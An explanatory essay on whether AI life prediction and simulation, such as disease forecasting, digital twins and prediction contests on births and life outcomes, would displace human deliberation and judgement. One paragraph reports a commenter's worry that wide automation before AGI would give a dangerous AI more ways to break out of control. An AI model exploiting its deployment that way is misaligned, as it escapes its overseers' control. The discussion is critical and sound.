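# Whether automated prediction and simulation of people's lives would change the role of human judgement in decisions

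## What do prediction, simulation and judgement contribute to a decision?

Automated life prediction uses statistical and AI models to estimate what will happen to a particular person, such as whether they will develop diabetes or repay a loan. Related work builds digital twins, which are AI models that use one person's data to imitate that person's answers or choices. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Delphi-2M on the records of about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study. The model uses a person's past diagnoses and a few facts such as body mass and smoking to estimate the rates of more than 1,000 diseases, and it can generate possible medical futures for up to 20 years ahead. *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* (Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues,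 2026) proposes a more ambitious but still hypothetical "digital life model". It would combine a digital twin with a model of the person's circumstances and a forecasting tool, then simulate that person's life after a choice such as emigrating or having a child.

Some writers expect automated prediction and simulation to take over much of the thinking people now do before they choose, while others expect the human contribution to become more valuable. Whether machines can do this thinking, whether people would defer to them, and whether people should are separate questions. The answers depend on which part of a decision is being considered.

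Here, a *prediction* is an estimate of how likely an outcome is, given what is known about a person and their circumstances. A *simulation* uses a model to show how a person might respond, or how their life might unfold, if a particular choice were made. *Judgement* covers the parts of a decision other than forecasting, which are framing the options, weighing outcomes, deciding when to trust a forecast, and committing to an option. *Deliberation* is considering reasons for and against the options before choosing. An experienced nurse may exercise judgement in seconds, with hardly any deliberation.

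### The parts of a decision

According to *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026), a person needs justified beliefs to choose rationally about what the options are, which outcomes each could lead to, how probable those outcomes are, and how valuable each would be. The person then has to choose, and somebody has to answer for the result.

Machines can help with more than the probabilities in a decision. In Villiger's example of choosing dinner in an unfamiliar city, an AI system can list the restaurants within walking distance (options), point out that a shellfish dish might cause an allergic reaction (an outcome) and find studies putting the chance at roughly 3% (a probability). It can also find descriptions of what such a reaction is like, which the diner can use to judge how bad it would be.

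Theories of rational choice tend to leave out answering for the result, which is most visible in organisations. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) distinguishes prediction, evaluation and judgement. Evaluation scores something against a criterion, while judgement settles which grounds matter and what to conclude from them. A further function is authorisation, in which someone with the right to commit the organisation decides that the grounds are good enough. Hill separates these functions because a technology can make one very cheap and leave the cost of the others unchanged. A person choosing a job performs all of them alone, often in a single evening, and so has little reason to notice that they differ.

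### Expected value, and a choice between two jobs

The standard way of combining the parts is to calculate each option's expected value:

$$EV(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(o_i \mid a)\, v(o_i)$$

Here $a$ is an option, and $o_1$ to $o_n$ are the outcomes it could lead to. The term $p(o_i \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o_i$ if the person takes option $a$, and $v(o_i)$ is the value of that outcome to the person. Exactly one outcome will happen, so the probabilities for any one option add up to 1. For each option, one multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds up the products, then picks the option with the highest total. The units of value are arbitrary, so multiplying every value by ten would not change the choice.

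Suppose an applicant has two offers. Job B is familiar work, and she is sure it is worth 50 to her. Job A might suit her well, with a value of 80, or badly, with a value of 20. She puts the chance of a good fit at 0.60, so job A is worth 0.60 × 80 + 0.40 × 20 = 56, and she should take it. After using a forecasting tool, she lowers the chance to 0.45. Later, she remembers that she learned a trade in the worst job she ever had, and she raises the value of a bad fit from 20 to 30.

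| | Chance of a good fit | Value of a bad fit | Expected value of A | Better choice (B = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her first estimate | 0.60 | 20 | 56 | A |
| After the forecast | 0.45 | 20 | 47 | B |
| After she reconsiders | 0.45 | 30 | 52.5 | A |

The forecast reversed her choice, and the new valuation restored the original one even though the forecast had not changed. When a bad fit is worth 20, job A is the better choice whenever the chance of a good fit is above 0.50. When a bad fit is worth 30, that threshold drops to 0.40. A forecast of 0.45 falls between the two thresholds, so even a perfectly calibrated tool could not determine which job she should take until she had decided how bad a bad fit would be.

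*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) builds an economic model around this division. It treats recent AI as a fall in the cost of prediction, and it uses "judgment" more narrowly than above, to mean the effortful process of working out what each outcome is worth. In the model, a safe action always pays $S$, while a risky action pays either a high amount $R$ or a low amount $r$, with $S$ in between. The world will be in one of two states. Prediction reveals the state, and judgement reveals what the risky action would pay in it.

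The job figures fit this model with $R = 80$, $S = 50$ and $r = 20$. The two states are that the firm behind job A grows or that it shrinks. Suppose the applicant has not yet thought about how she would like working there in either case. She gives the high payoff a 0.4 chance whichever happens, so the job looks worth 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 44, and she turns it down. A perfect forecast that the firm will grow would not change the figure or her decision, because she still does not know whether she would enjoy working at a growing firm. Suppose instead that she has no forecast but thinks about the job and concludes that she would thrive if the firm grew and be miserable if it shrank. With a 0.6 chance of growth, the job is worth 56, and she accepts.

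Prediction and judgement usually complement each other. Agrawal and his co-authors find that better prediction can make judgement more useful, because a forecast spares people the effort of judging situations that will not arise. The relationship reverses when judging is so easy that a person would have thought through both states anyway. In that case, the better she is at judging, the less a forecast adds. They also assume that only humans can discover the payoffs, whereas Villiger allows that AI can help estimate how much someone will value an outcome where the relevant data exist. How far AI can do this is disputed, but the calculation in the job example is the same whoever supplies the values.

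### Predicting an outcome, a preference, a choice or a life

Predicting what a person will do is very different from predicting what is best for her, though the two sound alike. There are four targets of prediction worth distinguishing.

An outcome prediction estimates the chance of an event, such as a heart attack or a good fit in job A. Delphi-2M makes predictions of this kind, and its estimates are used as the $p$ terms in the formula.

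A preference prediction skips the calculation and directly estimates which option a person would rank highest. Bioethicists have proposed tools that make these predictions for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that the original design uses population surveys linking people's demographic characteristics to the treatments they say they would want in imagined situations, and that a later design adds evidence about the individual patient.

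A choice prediction estimates what someone will do, which may not be what they prefer. A man who sincerely wants to stop smoking may still buy cigarettes very predictably. Many systems nevertheless infer preferences from choices. In Villiger's account, Netflix's recommendation algorithm succeeds when a viewer picks and watches the film it suggested, whether or not it correctly estimated how much the viewer would value the film.

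Simulating how a person's life would go after a choice is the most demanding of these. Register and colleagues sketch a design in which the digital twin and its modelled surroundings would change each other. For example, a simulated move abroad would alter the twin's attitudes, which would then change its later decisions. Hundreds of runs under varied conditions would give a probability distribution over futures. The tool would be meant to estimate both these probabilities and how the person's values might shift, which a fixed record of present preferences cannot do.

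### Why simulating a choice takes causal knowledge

Predicting what will happen to someone as things stand is different from predicting what would happen if one intervened. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) illustrates the difference with an old example. Regions of Europe with more storks also have higher birth rates, so a model can predict births from storks quite well, but importing storks would not raise the birth rate. In symbols, $P(Y \mid T = t)$ is the distribution of an outcome $Y$ among those who happened to receive treatment $t$, while $P(Y \mid do(T = t))$ is its distribution if someone set the treatment to $t$. The two can differ widely. If doctors reserve an intensive treatment for their sickest patients, those who receive it may die more often than those who do not, even though it helps them.

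The job example has the same gap. Suppose 60% of the people who took jobs like A report a good fit. Many of them accepted because they had reason to think they would like the work, so that figure may be too high for an applicant who is merely curious. For the formula, she needs the probability of a good fit *if she takes the job*. No record can supply it directly, because she will take only one of the two jobs and never learn how the other would have gone. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

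They work around this problem by comparing people who have the same recorded characteristics but chose different jobs. This works only if, among these people, the choice of job was unrelated to how each job would have turned out for them. Observational data cannot test that assumption, and more data of the same kind does not help, because two different causal processes can produce exactly the same observations.

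Existing "what if" tools often don't estimate the effect of an action. In *Modeling Diabetes Risk and Progression With Public Health Data*, Li, Amat and colleagues (2026) built what they call a digital twin, a model of health trajectories fitted to data from about 4,200 American adults. This is a wider use of the term than a model that imitates a person's answers. When they lowered everyone's weight by 10% in the model, the estimated number of diabetes cases fell from 576 to 478. They state that this is not an estimate of what losing weight would do. The model estimates the risk associated with a lighter person's record, and people can be lighter for reasons unrelated to dieting.

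When a language model plays the part of a person, changing one detail of the prompt can also change what the model assumes about details left out, an error that is harder to see. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) reports a test in which GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, acted as a shopper and said whether it would buy each of 40 grocery products at prices from zero to double the usual. About 1,000 Americans answered similar questions. Their demand fell as prices rose, as expected, but the simulated demand first rose and then fell. The study was meant to vary only today's price, but when the model was asked to fill in the missing details, a higher price today came with higher prices for the shopper's last visit and for a rival product. Telling the model about the experiment's design improved the results on every model tested, so the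 problem came largely from the ambiguity of the question. A life simulation could have the same problem. If the model is told only that an applicant takes job A, it may also change her other traits to fit the sort of person who takes such jobs.

*Causal Inference Isn't Special* (2025) disputes this distinction, arguing that estimating causal effects is just prediction, since both use observed outcomes to infer unobserved ones. This is a fair description of the modelling, and the new causal foundation models support it. These networks learn from many varied practice problems, then estimate effects in new data without retraining. But a rain forecast can be checked against the next day's weather, while nobody can observe the life a person did not choose. Accuracy on ordinary forecasts is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on forecasts under intervention, a point that *Statistics in the Age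 of AI* (2026) extends to decisions.

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, contrast two rules for allocating limited places on a programme. One admits the people at highest risk of a bad outcome without it, and the other admits the people whose outcomes it would improve most. These can be different people, because some of those at highest risk face obstacles that the programme does not address. The researchers accept that there can be good reasons to put the neediest first, but that preference is a judgement about the programme's purpose and is not part of any risk score.

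### From information to delegation

Systems can take on more or less of a decision, much as engineers grade driving automation by how much the car does. At the lowest level, a system gives *information*, such as that the applicant has a 0.45 chance of a good fit in job A. She still has to decide what she values and make the choice.

When the system gives *advice*, it recommends job B, which it can do only by using somebody's values. If it uses the figure of 20 for a bad fit, its advice is wrong for an applicant who would put it at 30, although its forecast is as good as before. The error is hard to spot because the recommendation doesn't show the valuation behind it.

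A *default* goes further, because the system drafts an acceptance for job B and sends it on Friday unless she objects. She can still refuse, but doing nothing now means accepting the job, so her judgement affects the decision only if she stops to use it.

Under full *delegation* the system both makes the decision and carries it out. Banks already let software block card payments that look fraudulent. To set the cut-off, somebody at the bank had to weigh the harm of turning away an honest customer against the loss from paying a thief. Agrawal and colleagues describe automation as judgement encoded in a machine's behaviour. Hill discusses the same arrangement in systems that act alone when their confidence passes a threshold and refer other cases to a person. People can use a policy to authorise a whole class of actions in advance, so that nobody approves any particular one. Whoever made that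 commitment did so without seeing the individual case, which makes it harder to say who should answer when the case goes badly.

*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) uses a second economic model to show that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would have made those decisions better. Widespread delegation alone would therefore be poor evidence that the machines were choosing well.

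## Why might prediction and simulation displace deliberation?

The case for expecting people to deliberate less is a forecast about behaviour, and someone can find it plausible without liking it. In its simplest form it has four premises:

1. AI systems will be able to predict what matters to a person about each of her options.
2. They will do this better than she can, and at less cost.
3. She will notice, and will defer to them.
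4. People stop doing what they no longer need to do, so she will stop deliberating about those decisions.

Premises 1 and 2 are about capability, and premises 3 and 4 are about behaviour. None of them is about what ought to happen. Welcoming the outcome requires a further premise, that people should decide in whatever way gets them the best results for the least effort.

In the Nautilus interview *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari predicts that people will follow algorithms' recommendations as they learn from experience that the algorithms choose better than they do. The recommendations need only be better on average, which he thinks is achievable because people make terrible mistakes even in the most important decisions of their lives. Harari favours handing over driving, but thinks it a bad idea to let algorithms decide what people study, where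 they live or whom they marry. He also describes a loss of skill that would make the change hard to reverse. After a couple of years of following Google Maps, he says, people no longer know their own city, so they can't choose a route themselves even though they are still free to.

Two terms in the premises are ambiguous. "What matters", in premise 1, could mean only the outcomes of each option, or it could include how much the person would value them. A system that forecasts divorce well may not be able to predict how much she would value staying married. What counts as a "need", in premise 4, depends on why she deliberates. If she does it only to find the best option, a better way of finding it makes her own effort pointless. If she also wants to understand her choice, or to explain it to her family, she still has a reason to think it through, just as people still have reasons to play chess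 although computers are better at it.

### Gooen's case for automating everyday decisions

Ozzie Gooen, who works on estimation tools at an organisation called QURI, makes the optimistic version of the argument in *Can/should we automate most human decisions, pre-AGI?*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less all the mental work people can.) He thinks that within about 30 years it might be possible to automate most of the decisions people now commonly make. He guesses, in an estimate he calls incredibly rough, that $100 billion of technical work over 20 years could produce systems that outperform most people on their top 10,000 decisions a year, or about 27 a day. His examples include what to order in a restaurant, whether an acquaintance is angry and which country to live in.

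Gooen admits that answering some of these questions very well might take AGI. But he argues that the system should be compared with the decision the person would otherwise have made, which is often mediocre and sometimes follows considerable distress. He asks readers who trust their own research to think instead of an 80-year-old choosing a health plan. He also cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on how often simple algorithms do better than intuition.

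Speed and cost matter as well, which means that premise 2 is stronger than the argument requires. Let $V_s$ be the value of the option the system would pick, $V_h$ the value of the option the person would pick after thinking about it, and $c$ the cost of that thinking. She does better by deferring whenever

$$V_s > V_h - c$$

Suppose a woman could find a dentist worth 60 to her by spending an evening on research, and the evening is worth 8 to her. A system that instantly finds one worth 55 leaves her better off, even though it chose worse than she would have, because her own choice would net her only 60 − 8 = 52. For a job, the stakes might be 20 times larger and the research might take five evenings. Her own choice would then be worth 1,200 − 40 = 1,160, against 1,100 for the system's, so she should choose for herself. Saving time can therefore be enough to justify deferring to the system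 on small, frequent choices. For careers and emigration, Gooen's argument holds only if the system chooses about as well as the person does, or better.

Gooen doesn't expect systems to take over all at once, and he borrows the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars to describe the change. At levels 1 and 2 the car assists a driver who remains in charge, while at levels 3 to 5 it drives itself in a widening range of conditions. Most decision tools would start at the lower levels, adding information or catching the occasional bad mistake, and many could be useful without going further. Starting this way makes the proposal easier to accept, but it leaves open whether people would keep checking advice that was nearly always good.

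Of the possible benefits, Gooen cares most about freed attention. Someone who no longer has to worry about which dentist to use can worry about global problems that technology cannot simply solve. He adds in a footnote that people would probably spend more time on other decisions once software had taken over some of their present ones. If so, automation would change what people deliberate about but might not reduce how much they deliberate. In Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, a collection of experts' predictions, Lia DiBello similarly argues that technology has always freed people for higher-order decisions by taking over mundane ones.

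Gooen concedes that large groups of people might become even less able to make basic decisions, and that the world might become too complex for society to steer. The first danger is Harari's point about maps. It also undercuts the hope that automating small choices would free attention for harder ones, since a person who has never chosen a dentist or a bank may be poorly prepared for those. Many experts share this worry. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Being Human in 2035* (2025), 301 experts predicted how 12 human traits would change by 2035. They expected mostly negative change in nine, including the willingness to think deeply about complex concepts and the sense of agency. Nobody has yet measured the decline they predicted.

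In the comments on Gooen's post, one reader objected that automating decisions before AGI arrives could make a catastrophe more likely when it does, because people would trust AI more and use it in more places, giving a dangerous system more ways to break out. The reader added that automation could have the opposite effect if people came to distrust the early systems or decided from using them that they never needed AGI. Gooen replied that the extra trust would probably not be a major factor, though he conceded that the extra ways to break out might be. He hoped that wiser decisions would include a safer plan for AGI, perhaps one that delayed it indefinitely. But he granted that it would be a problem if AI companies got better at thinking and still failed to see the importance of safety.

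In another comment, someone proposed a website where people would describe a decision they had faced, what they chose and how they felt about it afterwards. Visitors could then see how similar decisions had turned out. Gooen liked the idea but doubted that enough people would write entries. Even with enough entries, the site would have the problem described earlier with job A. For example, most of the people who emigrated would have had some reason to expect it to suit them.

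### Asking an AI whether to marry

Gooen worried that 50,000 kinds of decision might take 50,000 separate engineering projects. General-purpose language models have removed much of that obstacle. In 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander asked a forecasting service built on such a model how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The service gave a 7% chance, with 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of $8. Few people would pay human forecasters to spend weeks on a question asked out of curiosity.

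Alexander expects that people will eventually ask an AI whether they should marry a particular person. He imagines it reading the messages and emails the user shares to learn about the relationship, then giving a prediction, such as an 85% chance of divorce within five years, rather than a yes or no. He wants AI to show the same restraint on voting, by describing what each candidate's term might look like and then discussing with the voter which outcome would be better.

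Formally, this leaves all the weighing to the human. Someone who wants a child badly enough to accept a later divorce could marry despite the 85% forecast. In practice, so high a figure would settle the matter for many couples, because few plausible ways of valuing the outcomes would favour going ahead. A forecast of 45% would leave a couple with as much to think about as before. Alexander says the same about elections, where a forecast of a recession under one candidate and a boom under the other might be decisive. Accurate prediction can therefore reduce how much weighing people do, even when no machine does it for them.

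Alexander thinks people might listen to a machine's predictions, partly because a precise percentage that sounds absurd from a pundit seems natural from a machine, and partly because they may be slower to suspect a machine of political bias. But he is pessimistic, because people with a capable AI in their pocket keep repeating claims they could correct by briefly consulting it.

Alexander's own behaviour is a small piece of evidence against premise 3. He asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. One estimated 1% and the other 2.2%. The movement he belongs to had just committed much of its money and energy to securing such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably outside what these systems forecast well, and did not give up hope. He admitted that this looked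 bad in an essay predicting that other people would be too stubborn to trust AI forecasts, since he had rejected them the first time they seriously challenged his worldview.

He had reasons to doubt the forecast. The systems had proved themselves mainly on questions about the next year or so, and specialists had beaten expert forecasters on the future of AI before. But he didn't need to dispute the forecast. He could have accepted the 1% and kept working for the treaty, because a small chance of a very large benefit can be worth a lot of money. One person's reaction proves little about how most people would behave, but anybody facing an unwelcome prediction about a marriage or a career could use the same excuse, and it is hardest to refute in those cases. People find out within days whether a film or a route was well chosen, so they can learn from experience to trust the recommendation, as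 Harari expects. But most people marry only once or twice, and never see how the alternative would have gone.

### Why cheap prediction might make judgement more valuable

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fall in cost. *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), an early statement of their argument, holds that machine prediction is a substitute for human prediction, so the value of human forecasting skill will fall. Judgement is a complement to prediction, so people want more of it when prediction gets cheaper, much as cheaper printers raise the demand for ink. In medicine, a machine might estimate how a patient will respond to a treatment, but doctor and patient would still have to discuss how the patient feels about the risks and side effects.

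One reason for the complementarity is that even a perfect forecast is useless to someone who does not know what she wants, like the applicant in the job example. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb make the same point about rain forecasts and umbrellas in *Prediction Machines* (2018). In *Rise of AI will raise importance of good human judgment* (2017), they give another reason, arguing that cheaper prediction will lead people to make more decisions and so create more occasions for judgement. For example, someone who cannot tell one pension fund from another simply takes the default, but a cheap forecast for each fund would give her something to deliberate about.

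The formal model by Agrawal and colleagues shows how large this effect could be. It extends the choice between a safe and a risky action to a world with many possible states, only some of which a machine can identify in advance. In the others, thinking is not worthwhile and people take the safe action. In the earlier job example, the safe job pays 50 and the risky one pays 80 or 20, with a 0.4 chance of 80 in any state. If the applicant knows the state and thinks it through, she takes the risky job when it would pay 80 and the safe one otherwise, which averages 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62. The delay from thinking reduces this by a tenth to 55.8, which is still 5.8 more than she would get by taking the safe job without thinking.

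If the states the machine can identify have a combined probability of 0.2, her ability to judge is worth 0.2 × 5.8 = 1.16 on average. If the machine improves until that probability is 0.8, the same ability is worth 4.64, so better prediction makes her judgement four times as valuable.

The result depends on a human still making the judgement. Agrawal and his co-authors speculate about when that would be the case. In common situations, people already know the best action and can program it into a machine. Where no useful prediction is possible, a machine can carry out the default. Humans would be left with the situations in between, which are too rare to have been settled in advance but predictable enough to be worth thinking about. This role is much narrower than the slogan about rising demand for judgement suggests. It may shrink further, because a system that advises millions of people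 routinely handles choices that any one applicant rarely faces.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), qualifies the claim again by dividing judgement into two skills. Opportunity judgement is spotting that something could be started or improved, and in their model a better tool always makes it more valuable. Payoff judgement is knowing which action to take once the situation is clear. It may or may not become more valuable, because people put in less effort when they have a tool. Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 80% of patients correctly. If she puts in a little less effort with an AI tool and together they reach 90%, her knowledge of treatments becomes more valuable because she can apply it to more correct diagnoses. If she puts in so much less effort that accuracy falls to 75%, that knowledge becomes less valuable, though the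 tool may still be worth having for the effort it saves.

Agrawal and his co-authors found little research that measures these skills separately. The exception they cite is an experiment by Roldán-Monés (2024), who gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters improved in clarity, while stronger ones improved in credibility and in refuting their opponents. These results fit the idea that AI replaces skill in execution and amplifies judgement, but this interpretation is the economists' own, and debating is very different from choosing a career.

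### Can judgement itself be predicted?

As judgement becomes more valuable, there is also more to gain from automating it. Peter (2019), in a review also titled *Prediction Machines*, accepts the economists' account for the near term but asks which part of judgement will still be hard to automate many decades from now. He suggests that an AI with enough data and computing power could predict what a person would say if she analysed the situation carefully. This is harder than predicting her next choice, but it is the kind of prediction that could replace her deliberation.

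People are already trying modest versions of this. Every's *Can AI Learn Good Judgment?* (2026) describes how Dan Shipper is training an AI copy editor on 30,027 past edits suggested by his colleague Kate Lee. An editor makes the same kinds of judgement thousands of times and leaves a written record of each one, but nobody has a comparable record of their decisions about whether to have children.

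The economists' answer concedes a good deal to machines. *Prediction Machines* states that only humans provide judgement, but its next chapter is called *Predicting Judgment*. Driving involves thousands of small decisions, such as braking gently enough to keep passengers comfortable, and programmers cannot write a rule for each, so developers train the machine instead. Agrawal and colleagues had reserved the discovery of payoffs for humans in their formal model, but by 2025 they were describing generative AI as providing aspects of both kinds of judgement. Their remaining case for human judgement rests on how much evidence a machine needs, and it applies mostly to choices that are rare and personal. The older division of labour is still a common starting point. *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* (Bryan and Gans, 2026), for example, opens with AI making predictions and humans using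 them to decide.

A difficulty for Peter's proposal is that checking whether a system correctly predicts people's considered verdicts requires comparing its predictions with verdicts people reached by deliberating. If premise 4 came true for some kind of decision, people would stop producing new verdicts, and the system would have to extrapolate from the values of people who deliberated years ago. A few people would have to keep deliberating so that the predictions could be checked, even if the rest stopped.

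A blunter objection to relying on human judgement is that much of it is bad. Collins, in *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it*, quotes Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson on the "standard partnership", in which computers do the calculation and people supply intuition and judgement. McAfee and Brynjolfsson think this sometimes works very poorly, even when the people are experienced experts. Their view is compatible with the economic model, in which good judgement would be worth more when prediction costs little, because the model doesn't specify how many people have good judgement.

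### Stopping forecasting, weighing or choosing

"People will stop deliberating" can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. The weakest is that people will stop forecasting. A couple would look up their chance of divorce instead of guessing at it, then think as hard as ever about whether to marry. This requires only that systems predict outcomes well and that people believe the predictions. Gooen and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb agree that this will happen. Alexander's treaty suggests that it will happen more slowly where people have already committed themselves to a plan.

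A stronger conclusion is that people would stop *weighing* the outcomes. Lopsided forecasts would have this effect in some cases, but the couple would still weigh the outcomes when the odds were close. They would stop altogether only if a system could estimate how much each of them would value the marriage and its possible end, and they accepted its estimates over their own. A system's success at forecasting events is not evidence that it can estimate how much people would value them.

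In the strongest form of displacement, people stop choosing because the system commits them without asking. Someone who accepted every recommendation for ten years would still be approving each one. Harari would answer that she has authority only in theory, but she could still refuse the next recommendation, which she could not do if the system had already acted. Among the experts in Pew Research Center's collection, the computer scientist Raymond Perrault expects people to delegate simple investments to a significant extent, but not to fully automate decisions about marriage, children or where to live. Jamais Cascio, of the Institute for the Future, can imagine people being content to know that they are not in control, if they have come to trust machines enough.

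Cascio thinks a different outcome will be more common by 2035. People would still forecast, weigh and choose, but from a list that a system had already shortened. Some options would be missing because the system rated them obviously wrong, and others because they were hard to express in code. A person who can go outside the list loses little, but one who cannot, or does not realise that she can, may deliberate as carefully as ever and still never consider the option she would have preferred.

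## How well can the course of a person's life be predicted?

The argument that people will stop deliberating assumes that AI systems can forecast the course of a person's life better than she can. Researchers have tested models on grades, evictions, births, house moves and deaths. Most of the forecasts were poor, even when the models had thousands of facts about each person. AI systems do much better on public events such as elections and oil prices, where they now rival the best human forecasters. Both kinds of test mostly concern what will happen as things stand, not what would happen if someone chose differently.

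### From grades at 15 to age at death

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest with 160 teams. The teams used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, with 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families. The data came from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted.

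The organisers scored the predictions with a measure called R-squared:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is person $i$'s actual outcome, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted outcome, and $\bar{y}$ is the average outcome in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the average for everyone scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0.

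Suppose four pupils have grade averages of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0. Guessing 3.0 for all of them gives squared errors of 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 1, a total of 2.5. A model that predicts 2.9 for the two weaker pupils and 3.1 for the two stronger ones has a total squared error of 1.94, so its R-squared is 1 − 1.94/2.5 = 0.22. This model correctly separates the weaker pupils from the stronger ones, but its prediction for the weakest pupil is 0.9 grade points too high.

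The best entries in the contest reached an R-squared of roughly 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression did nearly as well with only four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome. Salganik and colleagues also found that the teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. The errors in predicting eviction and job loss were largest for the families who experienced these events, the same families a warning would have helped.

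One possible explanation was that the teams had too few families to learn from and ignored the order of events in their lives. In 2023, Germans Savcisens and colleagues introduced life2vec, which addressed both problems. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on registry data covering six million Danes, representing each life as a sequence of events. One task was to predict which adults aged 30 to 60 would die within four years. Breen and Seltzer report in *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (2026) that life2vec's predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the actual deaths, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which they consider only a modest ability to tell who would die.

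Age helps a great deal in predicting death, because older people are more likely to die in any given period. Breen and Seltzer removed this advantage by studying about 121,000 American men all born in 1910. They used facts from the 1940 census, such as education, income, occupation and marital status, to predict how long each man would live. Men with college degrees lived nearly three years longer on average than men with only elementary schooling, yet the best model explained only 1.3% of the variation in age at death (an R-squared of 0.013). Most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82, while the men died at ages from 64 to 95. A large difference between groups can therefore be almost useless for predicting how long one member will live. However, the census had no medical information, and the men were only about 30 when it was taken, which left decades for other events to affect how long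 they lived.

### Predicting 484 outcomes

The six outcomes in the Fragile Families Challenge might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from whether the child ate breakfast to the household's income. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R-squared was 0.03, which means the typical error was only about 1.5% smaller than from guessing the average every time. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than that guess.

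A few outcomes were far more predictable. R-squared was 0.63 for whether the child's main carer was married to the other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. These outcomes change slowly or follow a steady course, so simple facts can predict them fairly well. For height, a model using only the child's sex had an R-squared of 0.33. Adding the child's height percentile at age nine raised this to 0.62, the same as the best of thousands of models.

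Cantrell and colleagues measured how much better their elaborate procedure predicted outcomes than a model with a single variable. They call this difference "skill", a term from weather forecasting, where researchers compare a complex model with a simple guess, such as that tomorrow will be like today. The median skill was 0.01, and it was only 0.06 among the most predictable tenth of outcomes. Someone thinking about her future already knows her income and whether she is married, and can guess that both will probably stay much the same. A forecast that hardly improves on that guess gives her little new information, and so little reason to defer to it.

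These results may understate how predictable adults are. The median R-squared was 0.11 for outcomes about parents and 0.02 for outcomes about the teenagers, and the difference remained for outcomes that earlier interviews had not covered. Breen and Seltzer also cite a study that used about 4,000 variables to predict people's socioeconomic status in midlife, with an R-squared of 0.5. Cantrell and colleagues have so far analysed half of the families in their study and plan to repeat the analysis on the other half before finalising their results.

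### Who will have a child?

Having a child is closer to the choices people deliberate about. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a 2024 contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data from 2020 or earlier. One part used a detailed survey, with known outcomes for 1,382 people. The other used government registers on nearly 6 million people, covering their income, work, housing, family and social networks.

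Counting correct predictions would be misleading because only 15% of the people in the registers had a child. A model that predicted no births would be right 85% of the time. The organisers therefore looked at *precision* and *recall*. Precision is the proportion of people predicted to have a child who did have one. Recall is the proportion of people who had a child who were predicted to have one.

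Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 150 have a child. At the accuracy of the best register model, the model would pick out about 175 people, and 96 of them would have a child. Its precision would be 96/175 = 0.55 and its recall 96/150 = 0.64. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.55 \times 0.64}{0.55 + 0.64} \approx 0.59$$

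Low precision or low recall lowers the F1 score. A model that picked out everybody would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 0.15 and its F1 score only 0.26.

| Basis of the prediction | F1 from registers | F1 from survey |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, partner, existing children and education | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Stated intention to have children, alone | – | 0.64 |
| life2vec, or a language model, adapted to the task | 0.57 | – |
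| Best entry | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

The winning entries in both parts used combinations of decision trees, a well-established method. Of the people the best survey model predicted would have a child, 91% did (a precision of 0.91), but the model missed a third of the people who had one. The scores in the two columns are not directly comparable, because 22% of the people in the survey had a child and F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted the survey data to match the registers, the best survey score fell to 0.63. When they compared both models on the same people, the survey model was also more accurate.

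To estimate the ceiling, the researchers simulated a population in which only age, having a partner, intending to have a child and luck affected births. Couples who wanted a child tried every month, and chance determined when they conceived and whether the pregnancy lasted. Some couples who did not want a child had one because their contraception failed. The researchers then gave a model everything except the luck and measured how well it predicted births. Nobody knows what share of births result from failed contraception, so the researchers tried shares from 1% to 17%, and the ceiling varied with the share.

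The real upper limit on prediction could be lower, because nobody in the simulation separated or changed their mind. It could also be higher, because better medical data might explain some of what the researchers counted as luck. Either way, chance in conception and pregnancy explains only part of the gap between the best models and perfect prediction.

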